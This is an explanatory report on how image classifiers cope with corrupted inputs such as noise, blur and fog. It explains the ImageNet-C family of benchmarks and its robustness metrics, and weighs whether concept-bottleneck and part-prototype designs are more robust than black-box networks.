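# Robustness of image classifiers to corrupted inputs, and whether interpretable models are more or less robust

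## What are image corruptions, and what is an interpretable classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as bird species or kinds of skin lesion. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. The network can then be very accurate on new pictures of similar quality. Image corruptions are degradations such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, and they lower the network's accuracy, sometimes a great deal.

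An interpretable classifier is one whose decisions people can follow. Some compute the label from named properties of the object, such as "grey wing", and others from parts of the image that a person can point to. Many researchers have expected these classifiers to also be more robust to corrupted images, but that expectation is hard to make precise, partly because "robust" has several meanings.

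### A gull in fog

An image corruption degrades a picture without changing its correct label, and does not depend on the model being tested. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs of 200 bird species might be given a photograph of a herring gull in fog. A birdwatcher could probably still name the bird, and the fog was not chosen to fool the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes fifteen types of corruption with ordinary causes, each at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur comes from a moving camera, frost comes from ice crystals on a lens, and blocky artefacts come from JPEG compression.

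An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular network fail. For example, someone with access to the network could alter every pixel of a clear photograph of the same gull, by amounts too small to notice, so that the score for "herring gull" falls. For a classifier f, a picture x with correct label y and a set C of corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over the corruptions c in C. They define adversarial robustness as the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ smaller than some limit b. Corruption robustness therefore describes typical performance under changes that take no account of the model, while adversarial robustness describes the worst case under changes tailored to it. Earlier work discussed in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) proved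 that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

The photograph can also be sharp and still differ from the training data, for example if every gull in training stood in front of the sea and this one stands in a car park. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in real use, distinguishes two cases. In domain generalization, the test pictures come from sources absent in training, as when an animal classifier trained on some automatic wildlife cameras has to work on new ones. In subpopulation shift, the sources are the same but their proportions change, as when a classifier trained mostly on grey adult gulls is tested mostly on brown juveniles. Robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another, which is part of the reason for the benchmark. Models that withstand image corruptions can fail on shifts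 across datasets.

Lastly, the training data's annotations may be wrong even when the images are fine. This is also called "corruption", which causes confusion. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped the yes-or-no annotations ("has a hooked beak") that one interpretable design learns from. With 40% of them flipped, accuracy at identifying bird species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. This result doesn't show how well the design handles corrupted images, such as photos with fog.

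### From pixels to a label

In an ordinary classifier, a large pretrained network called the backbone turns the pixels of the foggy gull image into a list of perhaps two thousand numbers called features. A final layer then uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the features for each species, and the classifier picks the species with the highest score. This is called a black-box classifier because none of its intermediate steps is designed for people to read.

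Most interpretable designs keep the backbone and insert a step before the label. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes them all in one scheme: the backbone maps the image x to features z, a second function maps z to a shorter vector p that people can interpret, and the last layer computes the label from p. The entries of p may be named concepts or similarities to stored image parts. A classifier built this way is interpretable by design, but a corruption such as fog still passes through the same opaque backbone that a black-box classifier uses before it affects p.

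### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the entries of p are concepts that a person named in advance. For the gull, the model might output a high probability for "grey wing" and "hooked beak" and a low one for "red breast", then compute the species from these probabilities alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts and f predicts the label from them. Their main bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 binary attributes. Because the attribute annotations were noisy, they replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. A gull with its head turned away would still be labelled "hooked beak" if most gulls of its species were.

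One can train the two functions in three ways.

- Independent training fits g to the pictures and f to the true concept annotations, so f first encounters predicted concepts, with their errors, at test time.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's actual predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

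The choice of training method affects accuracy even on clean images. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured a test error of about 24% for independent and sequential training and 20% for joint training, against 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. The joint model closes most of the gap because it can adjust its concepts to help predict the label. But in a companion experiment on knee X-rays, a joint model with too small a λ learned concepts so poorly aligned with the real ones that replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased its error.

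Such replacement, called intervention, is a large part of the appeal of CBMs. If fog leads the model to miss the hooked beak, a user can set that concept by hand and the label updates. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, where changing the size concept from "medium" to "large" may change the answer from crow to raven. The paper also addresses a weakness of the plain CBM, which represents each concept as a single number and so loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. A concept embedding model learns two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability. The label predictor receives the mixed vectors, which carry more information than the probability alone, and a user can still read and correct the probability.

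This approach requires images annotated with concepts, which are expensive to produce. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead start from a pretrained backbone and keep it frozen. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, find the direction in feature space that best separates the two groups, and measure how far a new image lies along that direction. A sparse linear layer then predicts the label from these measurements. Where no example images exist, they derive the direction from a text description using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also avoids hand-labelled concepts, and extends the approach to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that much of the field uses to test its models.

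A post-hoc CBM can lose considerable accuracy when its concepts do not cover the task. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 70.1% for the original model and 52.0% for the post-hoc CBM. Their hybrid version, which adds a residual path (a direct connection from the raw features to the label), reaches 68.0%. But information on that path bypasses the concepts, so *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) counts the residual as reducing faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed explanation reflects what produced the answer. Even without a residual, good accuracy is weak evidence that a direction labelled "hooked beak" has anything to do with beaks. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a sensible control, which is to replace the concept directions with random ones,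 retrain the last layer, and measure the resulting accuracy.

### Parts, patches and heat maps

The other large family of interpretable classifiers explains decisions by identifying places in the image. In this report, a region-based design is any classifier that decides by summing or comparing evidence from identifiable patches, parts or masked regions.

Part-prototype networks are the best-known kind of interpretable classifier. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which divides the backbone's output into a 7 × 7 grid, so that each cell describes one area of the photograph. The network also stores ten prototypes per species. During training, it replaces each one with the features of the closest patch from a real training image of that species. At test time, it computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell, converts it into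 a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) with ε a small constant, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities. In a worked example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 to one from a Brewer's sparrow. For the gull, a user would see a box around its head next to the training photograph that the head resembles.

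Prototype networks measure how closely an image patch resembles a prototype in feature space. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, object that two patches may have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise. Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated this by replacing the bird prototypes of a recent part-prototype network with patches from photographs of cars. The altered network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in their review *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, mention that some prototypes also end up representing background patterns, and the user has to prune them.

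Brendel and Bethge chose a simpler design, BagNet, which computes evidence for every class from each small patch of the image alone and then averages the evidence over all patches. It ignores how the parts fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct ImageNet label was still among its five highest-scoring answers 87.6% of the time. Because the decision is a plain average, a map of the evidence per patch shows exactly what each patch contributed. Such maps revealed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it up.

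Most heat maps in the literature are post-hoc explanations, computed afterwards for a model that was not designed to provide any. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), is a common example. It takes the score for one class, calculates how strongly that score responds to each of the backbone's last feature maps, adds the maps together with those responses as weights, and discards negative values. The result is a coarse picture of the areas that favour the class. The method needs no retraining and does not affect accuracy, whereas an earlier technique that required a change of architecture lowered ImageNet accuracy by about three percentage points. Chen and colleagues argue that such visualisations do not explain how a network reaches its decision. Unlike the similarity scores in a part-prototype network, a Grad-CAM map is not used to compute the label, so it could be misleading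 about a model that classifies well.

### Two questions about the same photograph

Fog can therefore reduce a model's accuracy, so that it no longer answers "herring gull", or change its explanation, so that the concepts or highlighted regions no longer agree with those for the same bird in clear air. Explanation stability is the agreement between the explanation of a corrupted image and that of its clean original. Either accuracy or the explanation can change without the other. A CBM might drop "hooked beak" from its list and still identify the right gull from its wing. A part-prototype network might match the head to the same stored head slightly less well, and misclassify the gull as a similar species by a small margin.

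Baniecki and Biecek describe the greater robustness of interpretable models as a common belief that nobody has comprehensively verified. The belief is appealing because a model that must first identify features such as wings and beaks seems to have less opportunity to rely on fragile statistical patterns in the pixels. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) hypothesized this in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* and found support for it. Their CBM, which predicted the emotions in film music from seven musical properties such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, withstood adversarial attacks substantially better than a black-box network and about as well as networks trained specifically to resist them. They also attacked a network with the same bottleneck but no training on the musical properties, to check whether the architecture alone explained any difference. The comparison is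 careful, but it covers adversarial perturbations of audio rather than image corruptions.

The most cited evidence from images concerns backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, then reshuffled the scenes for the test, so that a cuckoo shown on a forest path in training appeared in a coffee shop. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Their explanation is that many species share a concept like wing colour, so the model sees it against many backgrounds during training and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. They would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and they note that the outcome depends on the kind of shift. Fog, for example, leaves a bird in its usual setting but obscures the wing and beak, which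 the concepts describe.

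## How is robustness to corruptions measured?

Researchers usually measure corruption robustness by using a program to degrade test photographs and counting the mistakes a classifier then makes. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built. It is still in use; Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), for example, adapted it in *SWORDBENCH* to test methods for removing a concept from a vision model's features. Researchers agree less on how to combine the mistakes into one score, and common scores can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

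### ImageNet-C and its relatives

The fifteen corruptions fall into four groups.

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, for example from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A program applies every corruption type at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which serve as test images. This produces 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images. The program randomly varies corruptions that also vary in real life, so each photograph gets its own fog pattern. The files are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also contains a little JPEG damage. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption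 Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) avoids this by generating corruptions in memory, and warns that the compression can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. Scores from the downloaded files and from freshly generated images are therefore not strictly comparable.

Classifiers should not train on these images, but they may train on clean ImageNet photographs, any other image collection, and other distortions such as uniform noise. Earlier experiments had found that training on one kind of blur does not prepare a network for other kinds, so the score of a network trained on the test's own corruptions would overstate its robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. Under the 2019 version, researchers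 are discouraged from doing so and should state whether they did. The 2019 version also supplies four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the final test, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

The rule is difficult to apply to recent models. It allows any other training set, but a collection of hundreds of millions of web photographs will include many that are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. LAION-C, a newer benchmark, uses distortions that its designers expect to be rare even in such collections.

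There are also smaller editions, which take much less computation to run. CIFAR-10-C applies the same fifteen corruptions to CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. Other editions use Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich cautioned in 2018 that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, so a result on CIFAR-10-C is only weak evidence about how a classifier of full-size bird photographs would behave.

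ImageNet-P measures only whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer while a picture changes very slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for instance, the gull photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The sequences cover ten kinds of change, including rotation, tilt and rescaling. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier's top answer differs. (Noisy frames have no natural order, so they are compared with the clean original instead.) ResNet-18, a fairly small network, had a flip probability of 15.6% on the rescaling sequences. Good performance on one benchmark doesn't guarantee good performance on the other. VGG-19, an older network, did worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C but had a lower flip probability on ImageNet-P.

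Flip probability doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier that called the gull a tern in every frame would get a perfect score. It also measures only changes in the predicted label, so the stability of explanations must be measured separately.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the reference model for ImageNet-C, misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. Let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5 of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet. The corruption error is

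CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over the fifteen corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

An mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, so it is not an error rate, although it is also written as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7%. Multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives a plain average error of about 61%, against about 79% for AlexNet. Because of the division, the same reduction in error lowers the mCE more on corruptions where AlexNet's error was lower. For example, a reduction of ten percentage points lowers the CE by about 18 points for brightness and 11 for impulse noise.

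A low mCE can simply reflect a model that was better to begin with. To measure how much a model deteriorates, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error rates, E₀ for the model and A₀ for AlexNet:

relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀)

The relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen corruptions. The formula printed in the paper could mean subtracting the clean error once or at every severity, but only the second reading fits the published results.

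Suppose that, over the five severities of fog, the reference model's error rates sum to 4.0 and a newer model's to 2.8, and that their clean errors are 0.43 and 0.24. The newer model's corruption error is 2.8/4.0, or 70%. Its relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error once for each severity, is (2.8 − 1.2)/(4.0 − 2.15) = 1.6/1.85, or about 86%. In terms of accuracy, the newer model drops from 76% on clear photographs to an average of 44% in fog, and the reference model drops from 57% to 20%. The newer model makes 30% fewer errors in fog, but much of that advantage was already present on clear photographs, since its accuracy falls by 32 points, only 14% less than the reference model's fall of 37.

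The 2019 paper's main historical finding was the gap between the two measures. The table below gives the paper's results, in percent, for some of the networks.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

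From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error almost halved and mCE fell by nearly a quarter, but relative mCE barely changed and if anything got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had improved accuracy but added almost no robustness. This conclusion applies to networks from roughly 2012 to 2015. Some larger and more recent designs in the same paper, such as ResNeXt-101, did improve on AlexNet in relative mCE.

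Relative mCE can depend heavily on one or two mild corruptions. AlexNet loses only 17 points to JPEG compression, compared with 49 to impulse noise, so the denominator for JPEG is small and modest differences produce large ratios. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative CE of 229% on JPEG. Leaving out JPEG would lower its relative mCE from 117.9% to about 110%.

### Accuracy drop and retained accuracy

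Many papers compare a classifier's corrupted accuracy with its own clean accuracy instead of using a reference model. Accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, in percentage points. Retained accuracy is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) uses it as its "robustness score". For each corruption, relative CE is the model's average accuracy drop divided by AlexNet's.

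The drop in accuracy and the share of accuracy retained can rank networks differently. In accuracies converted from the published ImageNet-C results, AlexNet falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 39%. AlexNet has the smaller drop (35 points against 37), but ResNet-50 retains a larger share of its accuracy (51% against 37%). Whether robustness improved between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50 in 2015 therefore depends on the measure.

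Either measure can make a weak classifier look better than it is. A program that answers "herring gull" to every picture in a balanced test of 200 species is right 0.5% of the time with or without corruption, so its drop is zero and its retained accuracy is 100%. A more realistic example is a bird classifier with 40% accuracy on clean pictures and 36% in fog, compared with another that has 85% and 68%. The weaker one drops 4 points and retains 90% of its accuracy, while the stronger one drops 17 points and retains 80%, even though it is right almost twice as often in fog. A plausible reason is that the weak classifier gets only easy pictures right, such as a large gull in profile against the sky, and these are also the most likely to remain recognisable in fog. The stronger classifier also gets difficult pictures right when they are clean, and fog is more likely to make it fail on those.

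This matters for interpretable designs because they often have lower accuracy on clean images. For instance, the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues was about 18 points less accurate than the original model on clean CIFAR-100 images. If a corruption halved both accuracies, the CBM's would drop by 26 points and the original model's by 35. A paper that reported only the drops could present the CBM as more robust, even though it would be wrong more often on both clean and corrupted images.

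Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, treat clean accuracy as a confounder. In their example, one model goes from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and another goes from 90% to 76%. Ranking by accuracy on the harder set puts the second model ahead, but they would like to call the first more robust because it lost so much less. They then evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that, on several test sets of new, unmodified photographs, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on the new one very closely. The fair comparison is therefore with what one would expect from a model of the same clean accuracy. They define effective robustness as

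ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the original and the harder test set, and β is a curve fitted to 78 ordinary models that had no special robustness training. An ordinary model has a ρ near zero, whatever its clean accuracy.

A model can have high effective robustness (ρ) and still be less accurate on the harder test set than a standard model. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial perturbations on the worst frame from a short stretch of video. The models' average ρ was 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the same network without the special training. They had lost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that their accuracy on the difficult ones was higher than that loss would predict, but still lower than without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore ask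 for an improvement in both ρ and accuracy on the harder set.

Effective robustness would be a good measure for interpretable classifiers, but fitting β requires dozens of comparable models, and Taori and colleagues caution that on other kinds of shift the expected accuracy may also depend on factors such as architecture. A study with one CBM and one black-box classifier cannot fit β, but it can report clean and corrupted accuracy for both, on the same backbone, so that readers can see whether a model with a small drop also had low clean accuracy.

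### Fifteen corruptions, but fewer weaknesses

The average over ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions depends on which corruptions were chosen, and Laugros and colleagues object that several of them test nearly the same thing. They measure this with an overlapping score. To compare Gaussian noise and shot noise, for example, they train one network on pictures with Gaussian noise, an identical one on pictures with shot noise, and a third on clean pictures. They then calculate how much more accuracy each of the first two networks retains on shot noise than the third does, and divide the first network's gain by the second's. The score is the average of this ratio and the equivalent ratio for Gaussian noise, with negative results set to zero. A score of 1 means that training on one corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help.

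They computed overlap scores for all pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a subset of 100 ImageNet categories and two architectures, which gave very similar results. The noises overlap strongly with one another, and the corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG) overlap significantly. Three noises, four blurs and pixelation make up eight of the fifteen corruptions, so a classifier that copes with lost texture gets credit for the same ability several times.

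To see whether this affected published results, they compared four training methods known for good ImageNet-C scores. All four helped more on those eight corruptions than on the other seven. The gap was largest for a method that trains on learned noise, which lowered the average corruption error by 21 points on the eight and by 5 on the seven. They also found two simple corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C, a uniform border around the picture and a uniform square placed somewhere over it. Networks trained with three of the four methods did worse on these than an ordinary ResNet-50. The square is particularly relevant to classifiers that decide from image parts, because it can completely cover a bird's beak and leave the rest of the bird untouched.

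Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already included. This would weight each independent weakness equally, which may not be right either. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights corruptions by how often they occur in the world. A wildlife camera at dusk, for example, produces a lot of noise and little frost, and snow and fog are irrelevant to a classifier of skin lesions. The overlap criticism is most serious when a paper reports a single mCE for general use. Results for each corruption let readers choose their own weights and show whether an apparently general gain came from noise and blur.

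Mintun and colleagues found a related problem. The ban on training on the test corruptions still allows training on others that look like them. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on pictures altered in various ways other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Colour alterations did not help much, but geometric ones helped a lot, apparently because the procedure overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, and the result resembles a blur.

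They then built an alternative benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. From 30 new corruptions they chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, as measured by their effect on a network's internal features, and adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network would have about the same error on both benchmarks. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. Every method that relied on altered training pictures had a higher error on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. One that adds patches of Gaussian noise during training went from 49.3% to 56.6%, losing nearly all of its advantage over the ordinary network. Five other networks whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training pictures did not do consistently worse, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Some methods kept part of their advantage on the new set, where the best combination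 had an error of 48.3%, so progress on ImageNet-C was partly real.

The four official validation corruptions do not solve this because, as Mintun and colleagues point out, they closely resemble the test corruptions. Comparing an interpretable classifier with a black-box one therefore requires training both on the same pictures with the same alterations. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly measure which classifier's training pictures looked more like the test pictures.

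### Can anyone see the object at severity 5?

At the highest severity, it is sometimes doubtful whether anyone could identify the correct label, since thick fog or heavy noise might remove everything that distinguishes a herring gull from a similar species. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing" and defend this range as a way to test each corruption comprehensively. The scores average over all five levels, so a fifth of the images come from the highest one.

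Images that nobody could classify do limited harm to comparisons between models. They add about the same number of errors to each model, which makes the models look more alike but rarely changes their ranking. They are a bigger problem for estimating how far a model falls short of the best possible accuracy. Taori and colleagues avoided this problem by focusing on unmodified photographs whose labels people had reviewed, so an ideal classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap between the two test sets. On ImageNet-C, the best possible accuracy is unclear without human scores on the same images.

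Another option is to test only at the middle of the severity scale. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used only severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. Their models labelled every pixel of a street scene, which may become impossible at a lower severity than naming one large object, so severity 3 may not suit classification. Reporting accuracy at each severity separately avoids having to choose one.

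How bad a corrupted image looks is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a network. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) compares four automatic measures of image quality, including some calibrated to human ratings, with the accuracy of three networks on ImageNet-C. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the rank correlation between quality and accuracy ranged from about 0.01 to 0.43. For single images, quality was barely better than chance at predicting whether the network would be right. The raters behind such measures judge how good a picture looks and do not have to identify what is in it, so this result does not show how often severity 5 hides the object.

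### Synthetic fog and real fog

The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern that the program lays over the photograph without regard to distance. In real fog, distant things fade first. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical model instead. For a point x in the picture at distance d(x) from the camera,

I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

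where R is the clean image, A the light scattered by the fog, t the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera, and β the thickness of the fog. If 90% of the light from a gull ten metres away gets through, then only about 35% gets through from a cliff a hundred metres away. The gull stays fairly clear while its background disappears. Someone studying whether a classifier relies on the background would get quite different results from this fog and from a uniform cloud.

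Their collection has 20 corruptions, most of which take the geometry of the scene into account. For example, nearby objects blur more than distant ones when the camera moves, and defocus affects only the parts outside the focal range. ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so Kar and colleagues estimate them with another network. They checked this approach on indoor scenes with known distances, where a model's errors under corruptions made with estimated distances correlated at 0.79 with its errors under those made with true distances.

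Kar and colleagues computed mCE in the usual way on ImageNet-3DCC, the resulting version of ImageNet, for networks that had done well on ImageNet-C. The general trends were similar, which is some reassurance about the older benchmark. However, on ImageNet-C a training method based on learned noise beat AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture, while on ImageNet-3DCC the two were about equal. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the types of corruption, so the new set addresses realism but not the overlap problem.

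A more direct check is to use photographs taken in bad weather. Agnihotri and colleagues tested street-scene models, trained on a standard set of city photographs, on both synthetic corruptions and ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in fog, snow, rain and darkness. Average performance on the synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance on the real conditions. The correlation varied widely for individual corruptions. It was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. Averaging over many synthetic corruptions therefore seems a reasonable way to rank models for bad weather, at least on this task, but a claim about fog in particular should be based on photographs of real fog.

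The connection is weaker for changes other than weather. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural differences between collections of photographs, while Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because the two studies used different test sets and robustness may transfer only between changes that resemble each other. The resemblance that matters may not be visible to people. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow, but it was still the best predictor of the four they tried.

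## How well do current classifiers cope, and what makes the difference?

The best black-box classifiers of 2025 lose only a few points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the original ResNet-50 lost 37. Interpretable classifiers are therefore compared with much more robust black-box models than they were in 2019, when the benchmark appeared. It is less clear how well this improvement carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, because many of the newer networks were trained on huge collections of web images.

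### Scores on ImageNet-C

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces a seven-billion-parameter backbone from Meta, trained on images without labels or captions. To compare it with other large backbones, the team froze each one, trained a linear classifier on its features using clean ImageNet photographs, and tested the classifier on ImageNet-C. DINOv3 had the lowest mCE, 19.6%. Multiplying this by AlexNet's average error of about 79% gives an error of roughly 15% on corrupted images, against 11.6% on clean ones.

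Smaller networks do much worse. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 53.6% for ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tested several dozen networks in a common framework, and most scored between ResNet-50 and DINOv3.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Source |
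|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain training | 75.7 | 76.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7 | 66.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0 | 53.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| MViTv2-L | 85.1 | 41.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| BEiTv2-L | 87.4 | 28.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| EVA-CLIP-18B, frozen | 87.9 | 33.0 | *DINOv3* |
| SigLIP 2, frozen | 89.1 | 30.0 | *DINOv3* |
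| DINOv2, frozen | 87.3 | 24.1 | *DINOv3* |
| PEcore, frozen | 89.3 | 22.7 | *DINOv3* |
| DINOv3, frozen | 88.4 | 19.6 | *DINOv3* |

Rows from different papers are only roughly comparable. For instance, the frozen backbones used images of 448 or 512 pixels a side. Among these backbones, clean accuracy varies by only two points while mCE ranges from 19.6% to 33.0%, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to which of the strongest backbones will handle corruption best.

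Noise remains difficult even for networks trained on web data. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Gaussian noise noticeably reduced CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise did so from severity 4. Only these two corruptions reduced accuracy consistently across the backbones they tried. They left out severity 5 because the object was often no longer visible.

A backbone's features can also change when accuracy drops only slightly. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes move the features of six large backbones from OpenAI and Meta. They judged the backbones generally non-robust, and found that the size of the movement helps predict how much accuracy falls on downstream tasks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work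 by Bao and colleagues in which CLIP's features became less spread out, both within and between categories, as corruption became more severe. A linear classifier's answer stays correct as long as the right category still scores highest, so it can tolerate some of this change. A concept score computed from the same features may be more sensitive to it.

A more accurate classifier can also have less trustworthy confidence scores. Wang and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. VOLO-D5, a large transformer, had an mCE of 42.9% on ImageNet-C, but its calibration error was 2.3 times AlexNet's. MaxViT-L had a similar mCE of 46.0% and about the same calibration error as AlexNet. Someone using confidence scores to decide which foggy photographs to check by hand would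 be worse served by VOLO-D5 than by MaxViT-L, even though VOLO-D5 makes slightly fewer mistakes.

### LAION-C and the problem of familiar corruptions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unseen conditions. If a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs recognises a gull through motion blur, it has generalised to something new. But a good score from a network trained on LAION, an open collection of billions of captioned web pictures, may only reflect familiarity with blur and compression.

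They support this in three ways. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. They also computed the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the feature distributions of two image collections differ. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, but about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark. Finally, current networks do almost uniformly well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and much less well on the new distortions.

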